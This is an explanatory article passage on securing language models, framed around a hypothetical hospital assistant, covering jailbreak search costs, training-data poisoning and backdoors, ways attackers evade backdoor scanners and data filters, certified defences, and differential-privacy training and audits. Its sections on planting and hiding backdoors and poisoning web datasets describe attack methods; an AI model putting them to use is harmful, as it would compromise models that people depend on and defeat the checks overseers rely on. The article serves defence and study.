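The basic idea follows from the rule of three. If a program tries 1,000 random combinations of techniques and none is a universal jailbreak, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 1,000 combinations of that kind are universal jailbreaks. An attacker who searches the same way would therefore have to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one. If testing each combination costs $6, an invented figure, the search would cost at least $2,000 on average. Timm and colleagues' calculation is more elaborate and also corrects for redundant combinations. The true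 cost could be far higher, and if none of the combinations is a universal jailbreak, the search will never succeed.

Individual attackers may still pay less than the average. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of succeeding for $600 or less.

The bound also depends on the search method, because the limit of 3 in 1,000 applies to random draws from one collection of techniques. An attacker who chooses combinations well may need far fewer tries, as FAR.AI's expert did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with a technique from outside the collection, or a program that adapts its attacks to the model's replies, could find a jailbreak for much less than $14,000 without contradicting the study.

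The bound also doesn't apply to people who get a jailbreak from somebody else. Once one attacker has found and published a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

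## What does checking the training data prevent?

Suppose somebody tampered with the vendor's base model before the hospital fine-tuned it, and the assistant now ignores its restrictions whenever a message contains four particular words in a row. Patients never type those words, so a clean result on even 10 million of their questions is no evidence that the backdoor is absent. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and a program that tried a million per second would need more than 300 years to test them all.

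Because testing does so badly here, developers have good reason to check the data before they train a model on it. How much checking prevents depends on whether the attacker runs the training or can only slip examples into the data.

### When the trainer is the attacker

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves that the bank may be unable to detect this backdoor.

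If the bank can only send in applications and read the decisions, the company can build a check for a digital signature into the model. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model gives the company's chosen answer whenever an application contains a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one such application. The company can do this to any model, but a bank that can read the model's code might notice the check.

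Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a bank that has the full model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. For one type of model, the proof relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For a neural network with a single hidden layer, it relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group of points hidden in a large random graph. These assumptions are standard in the field, but nobody has proved them.

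These undetectable backdoors apply to fairly simple classifiers rather than large language models, and the attacker must run the training. An attacker who can only plant documents in the training data has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues think this kind of poisoning would probably leave traces that statistical tests can detect.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. To install a trigger rule by poisoning, an attacker supplies examples labelled as triggered or normal and relies on training to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor.

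The proof has limited practical use because the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a hospital that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor won't have any. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500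 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

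The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

This casts doubt on advice in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that clean data mixed in with the poison gave little protection in their experiments. Further training on clean data alone did weaken a backdoor, but slowly.

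Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoors they planted in pre-training would survive post-training, or whether a complicated behaviour, such as an agent stealing data under particular circumstances, would take more documents to teach. The figure of 250 documents is therefore well supported for a simple backdoor in a base model of up to 13 billion parameters, but we don't know how far it applies to the finished assistants that people use.

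### Scanning a finished model

If poisoned data may already have got into training, the hospital can scan the model for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner samples text from the model, which may reproduce the trigger if it has memorised its poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/13)). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the scanner works on much larger ones.

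The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in random samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Other scanners have different weaknesses. BAIT searches for an output that the model is suspiciously likely to produce. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid this scanner, the scanner failed on all 16 models tested. In the eight where the attacker had used random noise to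 hide the backdoor, the backdoor still worked every time.

It may be easier to catch a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple probes of a model's internal activity detected when the model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a real attacker might try to hide a backdoor from the probes.

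### Six checks before training

Suppose the hospital plans to fine-tune its next model on the message archive and a public collection of medical pages and images. It can check this data in six steps, starting with a record of where each batch came from, who supplied it and what its licence allows. This keeps out material that is of unknown origin or that the hospital has no right to train on. The NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but can't rewrite. If staff later find poisoned data, they can use the log to trace its source and recheck everything else from that source. The log doesn't protect against a real patient who sends the clinic misleading messages, because it would correctly name that patient as the source.

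The hospital then verifies cryptographic hashes, which matter most for data that it downloads. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the sites' domain names had expired. Anyone who bought those names could serve new images to everyone who later downloaded the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

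The researchers bought some of the domains without serving any poisoned data, and over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. To test what an attack could do, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They looked for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none.

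Hashes stop this attack, because the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match its published hash. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But an image's hash also changes when a site resizes or re-encodes the image, so the downloader discards many harmless images too. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

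A matching hash also can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hash. Wikipedia releases copies of its text on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copying program reaches it, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if bans and limits on editing didn't stop them. Everyone who downloaded that copy would get the poison along with a valid hash. Wikipedia could defend against this by copying pages in random order or by holding each copy back for review. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

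Format and range checks mostly catch accidents. They reject an empty message, a patient born in 1825, or a body temperature of 370 degrees where somebody left out a decimal point. They miss false statements in the right format, such as "Chest pain can wait until Monday."

The hospital also removes duplicates, which would otherwise count too heavily in training and make the model more likely to memorise them. This stops an attacker who pastes the same poisoned message 250 times. Software can also find near-copies with small changes in wording. But the documents Souly and colleagues planted would have passed a check for exact copies, because each combined a different piece of ordinary text with different gibberish.

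Outlier filters, which remove examples that look unlike the rest, and content filters, which remove nonsense, might catch poisoned training data. Attackers can adapt by making their poison look normal. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks that got past a broad range of outlier filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks failed against the same filters, so filters do help against attackers who haven't planned for them. The three attacks aimed to increase a model's errors in general. A backdoor may require much less poison, which would give a filter fewer examples to detect.

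The last step is to review any changes made since the earlier checks. The NSA advises that whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and that developers should abort training if the database fails its certificate check. This stops an intruder who edits the archive. A human reviewer may also spot a clumsy bulk edit, such as one that deleted every message about children. The review can miss a malicious change by an employee authorised to sign, or an edit too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

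These checks are weakest for text gathered from the open web, which has no trusted original to compare hashes with and no editor to undo vandalism. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many of them. It describes filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor", and advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid such data for now.

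### A guarantee by majority vote

None of these checks limits the effect of poisoned data that gets past them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers such a limit for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose the hospital wants a classifier to sort patients' messages into urgent, routine and administrative.

The hospital uses a hash function to assign each training message to one of 1,000 groups. A message's group depends only on the message itself, so adding one message can't move any other. The hospital then trains a separate classifier on each group, and all 1,000 classifiers vote on each new message.

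Say a patient writes about chest pain, and 600 classifiers vote for urgent, 250 for routine and 150 for administrative. An attacker who inserts one example into the training data affects one group, and so at most one vote. The most damaging change is to turn a vote for urgent into a vote for routine, which narrows the gap by two. After 174 insertions, urgent still wins by at least 426 to 424. With 175, the vote could be tied at 425, and the tie-breaking rule might favour routine. The general formula is:

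guaranteed number of insertions = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

The −1 is not needed if a tie would go to the winner. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the hospital is safe against 87 alterations.

This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned data. It doesn't mean the vote was correct in the first place.

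The main cost is accuracy, because each classifier learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (60,000 training images) and on small photographs of objects and animals (50,000). The total training times below come from multiplying their time per classifier by the number of classifiers:

| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half of the test images | Total training time on one graphics processor |
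|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as the vote is right for fewer than half | 5 hours |

A classifier can learn to recognise digits from 50 examples, but photographs are much harder. Using more classifiers for photographs therefore made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

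The hospital would also have to run all 1,000 classifiers on each message, which is feasible if they are small. With large language models, this would be hugely expensive, and each model would have only a thousandth of the text to learn from. Free-form answers are also hard to combine by voting.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method that strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. But there may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is true, voting defences built from the most data-efficient classifiers are already within a constant factor of the best possible.

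### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also filter training data so that a model never learns something an attacker might want from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program searched each document for words on a blocklist and let through documents with fewer than two, more than 90% of the total. The strictest filter deleted the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which let harmless biology back in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

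The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also hard to put back. Someone with a model's weights usually needs at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo safeguards added after training. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This is plausibly because later safeguards only suppress what a model knows, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning.

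A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. None of the safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

The study also used fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered only about half of the questions correctly on a four-option test of potentially dangerous biology, where guessing would get a quarter right. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science the filter leaves in.

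### Traits that a content filter can't see

Content filters also have trouble catching traits that pass from one model to another through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cats", even though a filter for references to animals would have found nothing to remove from its training data.

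Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers have since reported it in Gemma 3 4B. Researchers still dispute how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on rather than the whole model. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, which makes the original results hard to check.

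The hospital might face this problem if it replaced patients' real messages with ones invented by another model. Staff couldn't rule out an inherited trait by reading the invented messages. The source log would be more useful, because staff could use it to identify the model that wrote them and then test that model for unwanted traits.

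## What does privacy-preserving training guarantee, and how is the guarantee tested?

The hospital's message archive could pass every check for poisoned data and still cause harm, because the messages are genuine and private. A patient's account of her miscarriage is useful training data for an assistant that will answer other patients who have miscarried. The hospital wants the model to learn from many such accounts without being able to repeat any one of them. Filters can only help so much because the private part of a message is often the part worth learning from.

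Language models repeat some of their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others described ways to extract it. One clue they used was that if the model predicts a passage easily but an ordinary compression program can't compress it much, the passage was probably in the training data. Today, researchers who have the training data often give the model the first 50 tokens of a document and check whether it continues with the next 50.

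Membership inference would be enough to tell the employer in the hospital's threat model whether his employee wrote to the clinic, even without the text itself. Researchers concentrate on this weaker attack because a defence that stops it also stops extraction. As Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues explain in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), an attacker who can't tell whether a message was in the archive can't extract it either.

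### How well attackers can recognise training data

In 2022, Carlini and another group published one of the strongest membership inference attacks. To test whether a record was in a target model's training data, the attacker trains many "reference" models, some with the record and some without it, and measures how well each predicts the record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's prediction is more like those of the models trained with the record or those trained without it. Few researchers can afford to pre-train even one large language model, so most studies of language models used cheaper attacks, which often did no better than guessing.

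That left it unclear whether the low-compute attacks were weak or language models were hard to attack. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their main score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the strong attack scored above 0.5 but below 0.7 on every model, and 0.553 on the largest.

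The attack worked better when models trained on the same data more than once. Against a model with 44 million parameters, it scored 0.620 after one pass over the dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Against a larger model, its score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for the hospital because developers often train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times.

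Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8 with attacks that need little compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies compared training text with text written after the model's training cutoff. An attack can do well on that comparison by recognising newer topics, even if it can't detect membership.

The strong attack was also a poor guide to extraction. Of the 1,000 records it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The hospital therefore has to consider the two risks separately. It also can't use these scores to reassure a particular patient, because they are averages over a huge number of records.

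### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, one on the whole archive and one on the archive without a particular patient's data. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. The definition requires that no outcome be much likelier in one case than in the other. As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski write it in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

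P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's data, and every set S of possible outcomes. "Every pair" includes the strangest record anybody could add.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which including one patient's data can change the probability of an outcome. If ε is 2, including the data can make an outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Delta (δ) is an allowance for breaking this limit, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one random message from an archive of 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000, although it would expose somebody every time.

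A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker's test answers "yes, her data was included". The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table leaves out δ, which is usually tiny.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate with 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
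|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | Practically no limit | Practically no limit |

The limit applies to every attack on the trained model, because the definition covers everything an attacker could calculate from it. It also restricts how much the attacker can learn. If the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that his employee wrote to the clinic, attacking a model trained with ε = 2 can raise his estimate to at most about 45% (again leaving out δ).

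### Training with clipping and noise

The usual way to meet the definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient for each example. The gradient is a list of numbers that describes how to change the model's weights so that it predicts the example better. An unusual message can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model. DP-SGD limits this effect and hides what remains:

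1. The program samples a batch, including each message independently with a fixed probability, such as 1%.
2. It computes each message's gradient and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit. If the limit is 5, a gradient of (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each number in the total. The noise is proportional to the clipping limit, so it helps to hide whether any one message was in the batch.
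4. It uses the noisy total to update the weights, then starts again with a new batch.
5. An accounting program works out the total privacy loss from all the updates.

The last step is necessary because every update leaks a little. Steinke and colleagues give a formula for one measure of the total, which is closely related to ε. When the loss per update is small, it is roughly:

total loss ≈ number of updates × (sampling probability)² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

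Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit. With 1,000 updates, a sampling probability of 1% and σ = 1, the loss is about 0.17. If a record had a 50% chance of being in the data, an attacker guessing whether it was there could then be right at most 61% of the time. After 4,000 updates, the loss is 0.69 and the attacker could be right at most 72% of the time.

The noise in each update is the same size however many messages are in the batch. Developers therefore use very large batches to make the useful part of the update outweigh the noise, so private training takes a lot of compute.

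### One person, many records

The guarantee protects whatever unit the developer chose for the proof. If the hospital chooses a single message, a patient who has written three times gets much less protection than the published ε suggests. With ε = 2 per message, each message multiplies the permitted ratio by about 7.4, so the ratio is 7.4 for one message, 55 for two and 403 for three. An attacker who accepts 1% false positives could identify a patient with two messages up to 55% of the time, and the guarantee sets practically no limit for a patient with three.

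The hospital can avoid this by making the patient the unit of protection, which means clipping the combined gradient of each patient's messages and sampling patients instead of messages. In the Google announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend protecting users this way when it is clear whose data is whose. This still wouldn't fully protect a child whose mother, father and grandmother have all written about his illness, because his story would be in three patients' data.

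### Checking the guarantee by attack

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and a privacy audit, in which developers attack their own training procedure, gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the proof, the code or the audit contains a mistake.

Suppose the hospital claims ε = 2, and an auditor's membership test has a false positive rate of 1%. Under the guarantee, the true positive rate can be at most about 7.4%. If the auditor reliably measures 20%, ε must be at least ln(20/1), or about 3, so the claim is false. If she measures only 3%, ε must be at least 1.1. That is compatible with the claim, but also with an ε of 20 and a weak attack, so a failed attack, like other clean results, can't confirm the guarantee.

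Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to expose a false guarantee for a new training method. Its developers had claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, a guarantee about 30 times better than the state of the art. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had trained on the image if its error on that image was below a threshold.

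The test correctly flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image, a true-positive rate of 4.922%, and wrongly flagged 174 of those that hadn't, a false-positive rate of 0.174%. At that false-positive rate, the claimed guarantee would have capped the true-positive rate at about 0.22%. After allowing for chance, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a mistake in the code, which divided by the batch size of 4,096 one time too many and so made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the error. Correcting it made the model much less accurate, so at least part of the method's apparent advantage came from the missing noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been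 enough to reject the privacy claim with 99% confidence.

Developers can reduce the risk of such mistakes by using shared software. For example, Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library with tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. These libraries also need to be checked. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that looks inside the code, because auditors who see only inputs and outputs have trouble with programs that chain many components.

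### Audits that need one training run, or none

Training a large language model 1,000 times to check a guarantee is impractical, but Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a training procedure with a single run. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, she uses the model to guess which canaries were included, skipping any she is unsure about. If δ is negligible, the guarantee limits the expected share of her guesses that are correct to at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2.

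If the hospital's auditor makes guesses about 200 canaries and gets 185 right, a bound from Steinke and colleagues implies with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. That would refute a claim of ε = 1 but not ε = 2. When they tested an image classifier whose proof guaranteed an ε of at most 4, they measured an ε of at least 1.8. The auditor in that test could see the weights at every training step, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

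The true value of ε in that test could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that, for some procedures, a one-run audit seems to give a value below the true ε however many canaries the auditor uses, so adding canaries may not be enough to determine the true value here.

Someone auditing a model that is already trained can't flip coins to decide which records go into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing records known to be in the training data with records known to be outside it. The paper likens this to an observational study, whereas the coin flips make a one-run audit more like a randomised trial. The two sets of records may differ in other ways, such as when people wrote them, so the method has to correct for these differences, and its result is only as reliable as that correction.

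### The price of privacy in VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. At the time it was the largest openly available language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, though it has only 1 billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one. Training took 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences in each.

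The developers tested the model on roughly a million samples of its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing its continuation with the next 50. It never reproduced the original text, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. All the Gemma models that Google had trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

The privacy came at a considerable cost in ability, as these benchmark scores show:

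| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may exaggerate how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. But we would expect the guarantee to cause the large loss on TriviaQA, since an obscure fact may appear in only a few training sequences.

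VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 when it writes at length. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of each model's writing that was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%. On AI topics, the averages were 43.2% and 51.9%. A hospital would have to weigh such errors against the privacy of the people in the training data.

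The hospital could instead take an ordinary base model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a way to do this with Gemma models. This approach would protect the hospital's patients, but not the people whose details were in the base model's training data.

Private fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model sorted news stories by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.3% after private fine-tuning with ε = 3. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 46.2%. For this small model, weakening the guarantee to ε = 8 gave up most of the formal protection but recovered only about two percentage points on either test.

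### When a private model still repeats its training data

VaultGemma's perfect result in the memorisation test was partly due to the choice of text. The developers sampled their training data evenly, so most of the samples had probably appeared only once or a few times. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of 14,460 such passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with about twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

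This shows that Google's guarantee gives much less protection to text that occurs many times. It doesn't contradict the guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. Diwan and colleagues also used 200 simple prompts to ask VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details that matched real people. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they don't know whether the model had memorised these details.

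The usual test, which prompts a model with the beginning of a record, can also miss a secret that is easy to extract with a different prompt. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers arranged training data so that a special trigger would make the model output a secret. The trigger recovered the secret in 98% to 100% of cases, while the record's opening words never did. The researchers then had one model unlearn the record until a checking program reported that the content was forgotten, but the trigger still worked 81% of the time. Ordinary training data is unlikely to be arranged this way.

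### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Hospitals that want to train a model together may prefer not to pool their patients' messages. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its messages, trains on them locally, and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator, who combines them into a shared model.

The changes can still reveal something about the messages, so the hospitals may add secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator learn only the total. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds the number to its change, and the other subtracts it from its own. For example, three hospitals want to change a weight by 5, 2 and 8. After they apply their secret numbers, the coordinator might receive 51, −21 and −15. None of these reveals a hospital's real change, but they add up to 15, the correct total.

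Neither method limits how much the finished model can reveal. Secure aggregation leaves the total unchanged, so the hospitals get the same model as they would without it, and that model can still memorise a patient's message. To guarantee a limit, they would also have to clip each patient's contribution and add noise.

### Defences without a proof

Because DP-SGD makes models less accurate, researchers have looked for defences that reduce accuracy less and still seem to work in practice. One scrambles a model's confidence scores for its answers. Another trains a second model only on artificial images made with the help of the first, never on the real ones. A hospital would be relying on a similar idea if it replaced patients' real messages with ones invented by a model.

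The usual way to test these defences is to run a membership inference attack on the whole dataset and report how many records it identifies. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate the flaw in this test with a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anybody else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, the average leak is almost zero even though that person has no privacy.

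Real models have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended image classifiers to measure the risk to each training image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of the training images on average, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In the hospital's archive, the equivalent might be a message from the only patient with a rare disease.

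The researchers then tested five defences on the most vulnerable kinds of image, with attacks adapted to each defence. The defences leaked roughly ten times as much as the usual tests suggested. DP-SGD leaked less than all five at similar accuracy, even though the researchers had to use so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. They used only one dataset of small photographs, so the ranking might differ for language models.

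This result suggests that DP-SGD can be useful even when ε is very large, because clipping and a little noise still make attacks harder. But a developer who relies on this no longer has a proof of protection, only evidence that the attacks people tried didn't work well.

### What differential privacy leaves open

The guarantee covers only what the model learned in training. The hospital's assistant also looks up patients' records while it is in use, and private training does not stop it from repeating what it finds. *TRAP* (2026), a benchmark that gives models tasks involving private information, found that models that did well on the tasks routinely disclosed that information when it seemed relevant. GPT-5-mini completed 75.8% of the tasks but scored only 10.0% for protecting privacy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.4% for privacy but completed only 61.2% of the tasks.

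Developers can add noise to the search, but this may make it much less useful. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the scores that measure how well each stored entry matches a question. In one test with a database of 22,880 entries, a model's accuracy fell from 55.5% without noise to 39.4% with ε = 1. With ε = 100, accuracy was between 52% and 55%, but that value of ε guarantees almost no privacy. If the hospital wants a patient to see only her own record, it needs access limits on the search tool instead of noise.

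The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that appear in many records. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. This makes a private model useful, since the hospital's assistant has to learn which symptoms often go together. But if 40 patients write about the same doctor's drinking, the assistant may learn about that too. Removing duplicates before training wouldn't help, because the patients would describe it in their own words.

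A model can also reveal something about a patient who isn't in the archive. If it learns that people who take a certain drug often have a certain disease, an employer who knows that his employee takes the drug can infer that she may have the disease. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because he could infer the same thing whether or not her messages were in the training data.

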